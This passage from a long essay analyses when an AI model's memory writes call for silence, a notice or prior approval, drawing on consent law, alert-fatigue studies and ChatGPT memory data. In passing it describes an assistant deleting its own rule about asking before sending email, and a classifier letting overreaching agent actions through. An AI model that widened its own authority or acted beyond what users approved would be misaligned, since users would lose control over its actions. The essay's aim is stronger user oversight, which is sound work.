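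Switching on a memory feature may not count as valid consent under the GDPR, which requires consent to be specific and informed. Whether a company relies on consent or another legal basis, Articles 13 to 15 still require it to explain what it stores. Article 9 also forbids processing health data unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception here is explicit consent, and switching on memory is unlikely to amount to explicit consent to store a diagnosis that the user never mentioned.

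Agency law has a similar test. Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal's consent excuses otherwise disloyal conduct only if the agent disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, and only if the consent concerns a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Most writes aren't disloyal, so the rule doesn't govern them directly, but it is a sensible guide to how far a general permission should extend. By that test, a principal who switches memory on has consented to the note about short replies, but probably not to the one about the heart condition.

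A memory may describe someone other than the user. If a user asks how to support a friend after a miscarriage, the assistant might store a fact about the friend, who has not agreed to this and will never see the notice. Telling the user does little for the friend, who would be better protected if the assistant stored less.

### How far each argument goes

None of the four arguments supports requiring prior approval for every write. The duty to inform doesn't require it for any write, because an agent meets that duty by reporting promptly afterwards. In agency law, the case for approval comes from section 8.09, which requires an agent to stay within the authority the principal has given and to follow lawful instructions. An assistant that deletes the rule about asking before it sends email gives itself authority that only the user, or an operator entitled to set the rule, can grant, and telling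 the user afterwards doesn't fix that.

The correction argument also supports approval where the first effect could do irreversible harm. This includes the email edit again, and probably the bank review, since the assistant can't undo having read private records. The consent argument supports approval for storing the heart condition, because a user can't explicitly agree to that without first knowing what the assistant proposes to store.

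A notice is enough when a change is material but the user can still correct it. The duty to inform and the correction argument both support a notice here, because the user would want to know about the change and might not discover it from the assistant's behaviour. For example, if the assistant infers and saves that the user prefers a certain seller, and this affects what the user buys, a notice is enough as long as it arrives before the next purchase. Honesty is a further reason for a notice only when silence would mislead the user, such as when the assistant has promised to report what it saves.

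The arguments require only that the assistant record the preference for short replies, even if we ignore the disruption of notifying the user. The user prompted the change, will see its effect in the next answer, and can find the entry if the change turns out to be wrong. The assistant still needs the record so that it can answer truthfully when the user asks why its replies have become so short.

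## What telling costs, and when it is worth it

A notice about a saved preference takes only a few seconds to read, but people pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. An assistant that announces every small change may teach its user to overlook the serious ones, so a builder has to consider how each notice affects the attention given to others.

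### How warnings lose their force

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured habituation directly. They scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their gaze on five consecutive days. Each day the participants looked at 260 images, including 40 security warnings that each appeared four times. On average, their eyes rested on 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. It fell more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed each time, for example with a new colour or a jiggle. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, another scanning study, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply on the second viewing.

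Few people see 160 warnings in 15 minutes outside a laboratory, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. Each weekday, 102 students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The instructions told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time, and warned that they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. The students saw about five permission warnings a day. Their refusal rate for risky apps fell from 87% at the start to 64% after three weeks. It fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%.

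Some of that fall may have happened because students learned that ignoring a warning was harmless, since the apps were safe, and not because of habituation. But that can't easily explain the gap between the two groups, whose warnings differed only in appearance.

Users probably stop noticing memory notices too, though not necessarily at the same rate. The students had to respond to each warning before continuing, whereas a user can ignore a line such as "Saved 2 memories" without even dismissing it. On the other hand, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found in an earlier scanning study that people habituate less to ordinary software images than to security warnings. There is little direct evidence about memory notices, but in interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), one participant said, "I don't really notice when AI does save stuff to memory".

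People may also never notice a signal. Android phones used to list an app's permissions on the last page before installation. In a survey of 308 users reported in *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers then watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones. Four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three people said they used to look but had stopped. About nine in ten apps showed such a list, so users could learn little from its appearance about which apps were dangerous. Reading the list didn't guarantee understanding it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant.

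Felt and colleagues hoped that the minority of users who pay attention could protect everyone else by complaining in app reviews, which 22 of their 25 laboratory participants read. Memory notices lack that safeguard because each one goes to only one person. If an assistant wrongly guesses that someone has a heart condition and that person misses the notice, nobody else can catch the mistake.

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of these alerts. Where experts checked the overrides, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. So a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors stopped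 reading the alerts. Similarly, a user who never undoes a memory that the assistant reports saving may agree with it.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for ignored alerts: overload, in which people get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, and desensitisation, in which any alert loses its effect with time. They examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, though desensitisation would predict that it should.

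That result conflicts with the students' behaviour, possibly because the alerts differed in usefulness. For memory notices, the result suggests that builders should remove useless and repeated ones, such as a new message every time the assistant rewords the same preference, before working on how notices look. However, clinicians are trained professionals who answer for their patients, and they get far more alerts than any user would get memory notices, so the effect may not be the same size for users.

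The closest parallel to a prompt about memory is the permission prompt in Claude Code. Users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

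Anthropic published these results to defend its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. But other researchers describe the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

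A prompt about memory has two advantages over these. "Save that you may have a heart condition?" is much easier to understand than a shell command, and it should come up less often. People also still read some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though plans may contain more to disagree with. An assistant that asked about every write would lose both advantages.

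### Horvitz's thresholds

A builder can weigh the harm of interrupting a user against the harm of guessing wrong. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) does this for LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype that read a person's email and guessed whether they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service. Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. The expected utility of acting is then

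EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

The software calculates the expected value of acting, asking, and doing nothing from *p*, the probability that the user wants the service, and picks the option with the highest value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the service and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.8 if they want it and 0.7 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.3 if they want it and 0.9 if not. The expected values are then *p* for acting, 0.7 + 0.1*p* for asking, and 0.9 − 0.6*p* for doing nothing. So the software should do nothing when *p* is below about 0.29, ask when it is between about 0.29 and 0.78, and act when it is higher.

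The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should be surer before it acts. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with longer emails before being offered help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. Users could set the utilities themselves, or set the two thresholds directly.

For memory, *p* becomes the probability that the user would welcome the write. When LookOut acted, it opened a calendar in front of the user, who could correct it on the spot, but the user doesn't see a memory write happen. The assistant can therefore act with or without a notice, and a builder has to weigh the drawbacks of each option separately.

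### A model in minutes

The following model is only an illustration. It measures every downside in minutes of the user's time, or in the harm the user would trade for that time.

- *q* is the chance that the principal objects to the change.
- *H* is the harm if an unwanted change stands.
- *h* is the harm an unwanted change does before the principal acts on a notice.
- *r* is the chance that the principal reads a notice.
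- *s* is the chance that the principal really considers an approval prompt.
- *c* is the cost of a notice, and *a* is the cost of a prompt.

The expected costs are:

Silence: *qH*

Notice: *c* + *q*[*rh* + (1 − *r*)*H*]

Approval: *a* + *q*(1 − *s*)*H*

If the assistant stays silent, the user suffers the full harm of any change they would have objected to. Making a record counts as silence here because it doesn't interrupt anyone. If the assistant sends a notice, the user spends *c* every time, and an unwanted change causes harm *h* if they read the notice and *H* if they don't. If the assistant asks for approval first, the user spends *a*, and an unwanted change gets through only if they approve it without thinking.

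Suppose a user reads half of all notices (*r* = 0.5) and really considers 70% of prompts (*s* = 0.7). A notice takes three seconds (*c* = 0.05) and a prompt takes 18 (*a* = 0.3). The table applies these values to the preference for short replies, the guess about a heart condition, and an inference that the user has a favourite seller.

| Change | *q* | *H* | *h* | Silence | Notice | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
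| Short replies | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | **0.100** | 0.1025 | 0.33 |
| Favourite seller | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.00 | **0.56** | 0.60 |
| Heart condition | 0.4 | 60 | 1 | 24 | 12.25 | **7.5** |

A record is enough for the short replies, but the assistant should give notice about the favourite seller and ask before it stores the heart condition. The first result is very close, since a notice would be the better choice if the chance of an objection were 6% instead of 5%. No builder knows *q* that precisely, so the conclusion to draw from the model is that a notice about short replies makes almost no difference on its own.

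A notice beats silence when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the time it takes, or *qr*(*H* − *h*) > *c*. If *h* is small, then with these values of *r*, *s*, *c* and *a*, silence is best when the expected harm *qH* is below about six seconds, a notice is best from there up to about 75 seconds, and a prompt is best above that. These thresholds are like Horvitz's, but they apply to expected harm instead of a probability.

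If most of the harm comes before the user can react, *h* is almost as large as *H*, and a notice prevents very little even if the user reads it carefully. This might be the case when an assistant has stopped asking before it sends email, because an unwanted message could go out within minutes.

### How one notice weakens the others

So far the model has held *r* and *s* fixed, but the evidence on habituation suggests that they fall as messages pile up. Suppose they fall in the same proportion as the refusal rate in Anthropic's test, which went from 17% to 5%. Then *r* drops from 0.5 to about 0.15, and *s* from 0.7 to about 0.2. For the heart condition, the expected loss rises from 12.25 to 20.5 minutes if the assistant sends a notice, and from 7.5 to 19.5 minutes if it asks. The expected loss with silence is 24 minutes, so both safeguards lose most of their benefit even though the builder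 has kept them.

Even one extra notice may matter. In the students' experiment, each additional warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. If one notice about short replies does the same to *s*, it lowers *s* from 0.7 to about 0.694. That adds about 0.14 minutes of expected harm on a single later prompt about a heart condition. Silence about the short replies causes only 0.1 minutes of harm in total, so the notice would do more harm through that one prompt than it could prevent, even if the user was certain to read it.

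This probably overstates the effect, because the students saw warnings that looked alike, and a faint line of text may not dull someone's response to a full prompt as much. Attention also recovers somewhat after a day without warnings. But some spillover is likely, because earlier research reviewed by Vance and colleagues suggests that people remember how they answered one warning and apply the same answer to new ones, even when the risk is different.

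The case for asking about the heart condition also depends on people considering the prompt. If *r* stays at 0.5, asking beats a notice only when *s* is above about 0.5. At the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, asking would lose 21 minutes, compared with 12.25 for a notice.

A builder can reduce this problem by changing what happens when the user isn't paying attention. If a prompt blocks the user's work, clicking "yes" is often the quickest way to get rid of it. If proposals wait in an inbox instead, as in Gemini CLI, a tired user who ignores them avoids unwanted memories but loses some useful ones. That is a good trade for a guess about someone's health, but it may not be for a deadline that has moved.

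### Thresholds

The simplest way for an assistant to protect the user's attention is to stay silent about changes whose expected harm is below some level. Anthropic's auto mode does something similar for actions. It lets Claude edit project files unchecked because the user can review those edits through version control. An assistant could likewise make small memory writes without announcing them, as long as the user can find and reverse them.

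*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts should show how easily the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. This fits the cost model, where *H* is low for a change that is easy to find and reverse. It also suggests that a builder could reserve warnings that change their appearance for the few changes that matter, rather than use them for every saved preference.

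But someone has to estimate the harm, and a stricter threshold for interruptions lets more bad changes through. For example, in Anthropic's figures for its classifier, a fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding a slower second check cut that to 0.4%, but the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a small sample of 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An assistant can make the same mistake with memory if it treats a user's request for flat trails as permission to store the reason for the request.

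*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways of interrupting users less. It finds that only screening by risk is claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, and that no product had adopted it. Auto mode now comes close to doing so. The survey is more critical of "always allow" buttons, which spare the user later prompts by quietly widening what the agent may do.

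*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists three remedies for alert fatigue: ranking alerts by severity, making doctors justify overriding serious ones, and using software that learns which alerts each doctor ignores. All three have worked only on a small scale, in single-site studies. The third would be risky for notices about memory changes, because an assistant that stops announcing whatever the user ignores could hide serious changes from the people who pay the least attention.

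### Digests and grouping

A digest collects several changes into one message. Suppose an assistant makes seven small changes in a week, each like the preference for short replies. The total loss is 0.70 minutes if the assistant says nothing and 0.72 if it sends seven separate notices. A weekly digest might take 0.15 minutes to read, and the delay might raise *h* from 0.1 to 0.5 because unwanted changes last longer. The total loss is then 0.59 minutes, less than with either alternative.

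A digest arrives too late for changes that can do harm quickly. If waiting a week raised *h* for the heart condition from 1 to 20 minutes, the cost of a notice would rise from 12.25 to about 16. Each item is also easier to miss in a long list. The assistant should therefore report each serious change in its own message when it happens, and can leave the rest for the digest.

A digest also needs to come at a good time. Doctors in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. By analogy, a list of new memories at the start of a conversation would get in the way of what the user came to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) observes that most current agents work through a task without stopping, and that users inspect only the final result.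 The end of a task is therefore a more promising time, since users could look over the memory changes along with the result.

Grouping combines messages by subject, whatever their timing. One doctor in the hospital interviews wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. An assistant that learns five things while planning a holiday could send one notice about the trip. Grouping also reduces the repeated alerts that made Ancker's clinicians less responsive. But the notice still has to name anything surprising. If one of the details is a heart condition, the notice should mention it rather than just say "Saved 5 details about your trip."

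### User-set levels

People differ in how much they want to be told, and a setting lets them choose. Someone who shares a computer with family may want a notice for every memory, while a programmer may want none. In the model, each user has their own *c*, *a* and *H*, which the builder can only guess.

Settings work less well when people choose them just to stop interruptions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode now sets such broad rules aside. Settings also require users to predict what they will want later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents that found that a permission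 set in advance may not fit a later situation.

Some people don't want to manage settings. In the disability interviews, one participant thought that controls over what the assistant carries between sessions would "probably be overwhelming", but still wanted a way to make it forget health symptoms. That suggests giving users a single choice between more and fewer notices, and requiring approval for a few kinds of change either way.

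A builder can also avoid the problem by storing less. *What should AI forget?* (2026) argues that assistants should keep some information out of memory by default, because otherwise users have to spot each mistake and repair it "one memory at a time". To include this option in the model, let *B* be the benefit of a memory that the user welcomes. Not saving it loses an expected (1 − *q*)*B*, which is 0.6*B* for the heart condition. The loss from asking is 7.5 minutes, so the assistant should neither save the guess nor ask about it unless the memory would be worth at least 12.5 minutes to a user who wanted it. The memory is probably worth less than that to someone who asked about hiking once.

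### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out harm to anyone other than the principal. A stored fact about a user's friend may suit the user, so *q* is low, but harm the friend. Adding the friend's harm to *H* doesn't fix this, because *H* counts only when the user objects.

An assistant must get explicit consent where the rules require it, stay within its authority and answer truthfully, even when doing so takes more time than it saves. A builder should apply these requirements first and use the model of time spent and saved only to choose among the options that remain.

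Rare disasters are also easy to miss in an average. A one in a million chance of losing a million minutes has the same expected loss as losing one minute for certain, but few people would regard the two as equal. For changes that could expose someone's finances or private life, a builder should consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the average.

Notices can also help users understand an assistant's memory. *What should AI forget?* notes that users often have an incomplete idea of what an assistant remembers and how this affects its answers. A few notices in the first week could teach them what it tends to save and where to find it, which would make the record more useful later. That is a reason to announce even small changes at first and then gradually announce fewer.

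The company that estimates *q* may prefer a low figure, because it means fewer interruptions and more stored data. It can test its estimate by occasionally announcing a random sample of the changes it normally only records, and counting how many users undo. Users who don't read the notice won't undo anything, so the company should count only those who open it. Even then, some will leave a memory they dislike because removing it seems like too much trouble.

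## Memories and learned preferences about the user

The number of notices a user would get about memories depends on how many memories the assistant saves and how many of those the user asked it to save. Researchers have counted both in chat histories that ChatGPT users donated.

### What ChatGPT saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from the United States and Europe, who had requested their own data under the GDPR. When ChatGPT saved a memory during a conversation, it called a tool named `bio`, and the exported data shows each call. The researchers collected these calls, along with the user's message just before each one, and found 2,050 memories across 65 of the 80 users.

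The researchers searched those messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget" to see who had started each write. Only 84 memories (4%) followed an explicit request, so they attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT's initiative. A keyword search can miss requests such as "from now on, answer in French" and can wrongly count questions such as "how do I save this file?" The phrases listed in the paper are also all English, though 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Unless the researchers also searched for equivalents in those languages, they will have missed some requests.

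The 96% is therefore approximate, but a larger analysis also found that users requested few of the memories. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella had OpenAI's GPT-5 label 12,112 memories from 766 of the more than 1,200 users who had donated their data. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. The true share may be higher, because it is often hard to tell from a memory's text whether someone requested it, and Garimella doesn't say whether GPT-5 also saw the conversation.

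Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label what the memories contained. It found personal data in 28% of them, and 7% contained the kinds that the GDPR protects most strictly, such as data about health and religion. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company trains ChatGPT not to do so unless the user asks. These labels are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 memories themselves and agreed with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average.

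GPT-4o also identified psychological content in 52% of the memories, but nearly three-quarters of those recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. "Likes short replies" would probably count. Garimella found that about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. But others contained lists of prescribed drugs with their doses, and one student's username and password for a database.

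Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said, but the figure measures word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's history, including earlier memories. The overlap with only the message that prompted the write was 47%. Shared words don't show that a memory is true, and counting earlier memories as evidence means that a false memory can support later ones.

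In a separate, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Some of the memories rated unsupported may have been accurate, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

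These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an assistant would need to interrupt people. ChatGPT saved about 32 memories for each user who had any. If GPT-4o's labels are right, about seven went beyond what the user had said, and about two contained the most strictly protected kinds of data. ChatGPT could have announced every inferred memory and asked before saving every sensitive one with about nine messages per user. That is fewer than one a week, since the study required at least 90 days of active use. Heavy users would have received more, and an assistant that saves memories more often than ChatGPT did would have to be more selective about when to interrupt.

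### Uninvited memories and undisclosed ones

Dash and colleagues measured whether users had asked for a memory, but not whether users were told about it. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT "tells you when it saves or updates a saved memory", so it may have announced many of the memories that nobody had requested. Garimella writes that the system "quietly summarized what seemed useful", but neither analysis tested whether a notice appeared or whether anyone read it.

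If users are surprised by their memories because no notice appeared, the builder should add one. If they overlooked a notice, a second one of the same kind won't help much, and the builder should make the notice more detailed or ask for approval in the cases that matter. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by showing people their saved memories and asking which ones they remember being told about.

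OpenAI's description of the feature may add to the surprise. Its page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", but only a small minority of the saved memories in the donated data fit that definition on either count. OpenAI's main help page is more accurate because it adds that ChatGPT may also save details it finds useful.

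Users may welcome a memory they didn't ask the assistant to save. Someone who mentions being vegetarian while asking for a recipe would probably be annoyed to have to repeat it later, and few people would think to say "remember that".

### From a list of notes to a profile

ChatGPT saved the donated memories as separate entries and could announce each one as it saved it. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, at first only for paying customers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, describes one effect of this in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025). He uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the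 setting and that he had mentioned being there before.

With the old feature, Willison could read the notes and delete any he didn't want to influence later work. He objected that the new one "removes that control completely". He had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could identify where a photo was taken, because ChatGPT already had information about where he lived. With a carefully worded prompt, he got ChatGPT to print what appeared to be its profile of him, which included how he checks facts, his fondness for pelicans, and the share of his recent messages that counted as "good interaction quality". He admitted that the details in the summary were well chosen. In August 2025, OpenAI added a version of what he had asked for, memory that stays within a single project.

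At first the profile supplemented the saved entries. OpenAI's June 2026 system relies on background writing alone because, OpenAI says, saved entries tend to go out of date. OpenAI's own tests partly support this claim. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. The newer system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests.

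Users can now read a summary of the profile and correct it, but some preferred the old list of saved memories. One contributor to an OpenAI forum thread, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", choosing entries to make ChatGPT behave in a particular way. OpenAI lets some users return to the old list. Heloir Yan, in *ChatGPT's Dreaming Is Not Memory. It's Your Context Layer, Gone*, accepts that the new system fixes the problem of outdated memories but objects that "you will not see the edits". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* warns that a profile like this is harder to audit than a list.

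An editable summary, such as the one Google introduced in November 2026, answers part of Willison's complaint because users can fix what they see. It doesn't answer Yan's, because someone who reads the summary in March and again in June has to work out from memory what changed.

### How to announce changes to a profile

A background process may rewrite a user's profile every night, and most of its edits will only change the wording. Announcing every rewrite would be pointless, so a builder can announce only the edits that change the information about the user.

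The product layer would keep a copy of the profile as the user last saw it. After each rewrite, the software would break the old and new versions into separate claims, such as "lives in Leeds" or "is learning Spanish", and match the claims that mean the same thing. The unmatched claims are the ones the process added, dropped or altered, and the software can treat each of them like an ordinary write. It could hold a new claim about health for approval, put a new guess about taste in a weekly digest, and only log a new job title that the user had mentioned.

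When deciding whether to tell the user about a change to their profile, the assistant has to compare the profile with the version the user last saw, not with the previous night's. Suppose a profile says that someone asked for flat trails. One nightly rewrite changes this to "prefers easy trails", the next to "avoids physical exertion", and a third to "may have a health condition". Each edit looks small, so an assistant that checks only against the previous night's version might report none of them, even though the claim about health is plainly new to the user.

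The software also has to compare the whole memory, not just the summary page, because the details that OpenAI leaves out as "unsuitable for the summary" could be the ones a user would most want to know about. Matching claims requires a language model, which will sometimes treat "avoids steep trails" and "can't manage steep trails" as equivalent, so a builder should keep the earlier versions for a person to check. OpenAI already lists version history among the controls for saved memories on some plans.

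People who use memory to configure an assistant need firmer protection. The builder could let them pin an entry so that the background process can't change or delete it without approval. Even when an entry isn't pinned, the process shouldn't replace what the user stated with its own inference without telling them.

Careful wording can make some notices unnecessary. In OpenAI's example of automatic updating, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the month has passed. If the user cancelled the trip, the system has replaced a true statement with a false one. "You planned to visit Singapore in July 2026" would be true whether or not the user went.

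### Preferences that go out of date

If the assistant tells the user when it saves a preference, the user can reject a wrong guess. But this doesn't catch a preference that was correct when saved and later became outdated, because the user would have had no reason to object at the time.

Models make many mistakes even in the easiest cases, where a memory has a date attached. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested what assistants do when a user returns after an appointment has passed. The day before the appointment, all 40 responses correctly treated it as upcoming. Four months after it, 18 of 39 responses still treated it as upcoming. Giving the models information about the time reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. In one such condition, the errors became more common as the gap grew, from 18 of 93 cases after one month to 30 of 93 after four. Putting a date in a memory therefore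 isn't enough to ensure that the model takes account of it. Ordinary code can compare two dates reliably, so the product layer could remove or relabel expired entries before the model reads them.

People rarely say how long a preference will last, and preferences often change because of an event. For example, someone who always wanted restaurants near the office might mention having retired. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an article written by an AI, summarises a study that tested nine models on 27,720 items about changed preferences. When the user said outright that a preference had changed, the models almost always followed the new one. When an event only implied the change, the models got between 2.2% and 13.3% right, while people got 93.3%.

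The models hadn't simply lost track of a long conversation, and giving them more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Some worked out correctly what the event meant for the user but were no more likely to act on it. Presenting the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of a test raised accuracy by 52 points, which suggests the low scores partly reflect the test format. But this change also led the models to override preferences that users had stated explicitly.

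Even explicit changes may be less safe than that study suggests. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a simulated user gave a preference and then replaced it. After one replacement, the models returned the current preference in 88 of 120 cases. When the user later said they were "still thinking about" the old option, the models returned the current one in only 25 of 120. The remark is ambiguous, so a person might hesitate too. The experiment doesn't show how people or the strongest models would do.

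To avoid either ignoring an event or overreacting to it, an assistant has to mention when the event conflicts with a stored preference. If a user who has retired asks for a lunch recommendation, the assistant can suggest somewhere near home and add that it has stopped assuming they want to eat near the office. The user then learns about the old preference when it matters and can correct the new guess in a few words. To do this, the assistant needs to know how old the preference is, what it was based on, and whether the user stated it, so a memory entry with only "prefers restaurants near the office" is not enough.

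### Whether naming a guess draws out more

One privacy objection to announcing inferences is that users may reveal more when they correct them. If an assistant tells someone it has guessed that they have a heart condition, they may reply that it's actually diabetes. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied a similar effect in ordinary conversation.

One study simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and disability, drawn from American census survey data. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant that could consult its memory and 80 with one that couldn't. The assistant summarised every conversation in both cases, and a model then tried to infer the users' attributes from the summaries. Memory improved the replies, but over time it also made the summaries reveal more about the users.

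Users made the extra disclosures after the assistant had replied. In their opening messages, they revealed the exact value of an attribute about equally often with and without memory (21.2% and 20.5%). In later messages, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. In more than a third of its replies with memory, the assistant referred to something from an earlier session, often taking it for granted. Users then confirmed it or didn't correct it, and the next summary recorded it as known. The effect of these references also compounded across sessions. When the researchers removed every mention of an attribute for ten sessions, later disclosures fell about twice as much as the effect of single replies would predict.

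Users couldn't easily avoid revealing their attributes. Correcting a wrong value revealed the right one. Refusing to discuss an attribute also revealed information, at least in runs where the simulated users had instructions not to state their attributes. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess that the user had a disability or lacked health insurance. As a result, its guesses were more accurate for users to whom this applied and less accurate for everyone else.

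Real people may react differently, though a pilot with eight participants suggested the same result. Kaneko and colleagues didn't test notices about saved memories. A notice that names a guess resembles the confirmation questions they studied, so the objection is plausible. But the loop occurred without any such notices. An assistant that silently stores a guess that the user has a heart condition, then recommends gentle exercise "given your health", mentions the guess in much the same way, and the user has had no chance to delete the entry first. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against storing and using a sensitive guess than against disclosing it.

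It also suggests how to design the notice. The most successful remedy was instructing the assistant not to state, assume or ask about a user's attributes unless the user raised them. In tests on two models, this reduced leakage to about the level seen without memory, and the replies were just as helpful. Removing personal details from the summaries before storing them made the assistant noticeably worse at continuing earlier conversations.

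A notice can comply with that instruction if the product layer shows it outside the conversation and lets the user delete the memory without giving a reason. The process that writes memories shouldn't treat the user's response as new evidence. If the software needs to avoid drawing the same conclusion again, it should store a general rule, such as "save no guesses about health". An entry reading "user rejected heart condition" would preserve the guess the user tried to remove.

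### Short replies and the hiking question

The preference for short replies in case (a) may be less harmless than it looked, because the user can see that an answer is short but may not notice that it left out a warning. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), four of the five models tested became 5 to 14 percentage points more likely to omit critical information from later answers on unrelated topics when they had saved a preference for brevity themselves. Between 75% and 94% of these omissions came with no sign that anything was missing. A stored preference for short answers also made models more likely to choose an option for the user without explaining the trade-off.

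In the cost model, this preference fell almost exactly on the line between a record and a notice, so even a little extra harm favours telling the user. The assistant can do so with almost no extra interruption, because the user has just complained for the second time and expects a response. Once the save has succeeded, the assistant can add that it will keep answers short in later chats too. If a background process draws the conclusion overnight, a log entry and a line in the next digest are enough.

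The wording of the entry matters more than the notice. "Asked twice on 3 December for shorter answers; keep warnings and important trade-offs" is much less likely to cause harm than "prefers short, simple answers". When the assistant needs to write at length, it should say why, or the user may think it has forgotten the preference. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when assistants should set a valid preference aside, distinguishes between replies that acknowledge setting the preference aside and replies that do so without comment.

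In case (b), the assistant shouldn't save the heart condition. It can save that the user asked for flat trails with places to sit. That is just as useful the next time they plan a walk, and it leaves open whether they have a heart condition, a bad knee or an elderly parent coming along. Since the user supplied this information and it reveals little, a record of the change is enough.

In some products, such as a health coach, the assistant has a good reason to remember medical details. It should ask whether the user wants it to remember any health information, a question they can answer without confirming or denying a particular guess. If they agree and later mention a condition, the assistant can show them the exact entry before saving it.

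The donated memories contained health information, so a builder can't rely on the model's training alone to keep guesses about a user's health out of memory. The product layer should check new health claims, including those from a background process, before they enter memory and hold any the user hasn't approved.

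## Changes to the assistant's own instructions and skills

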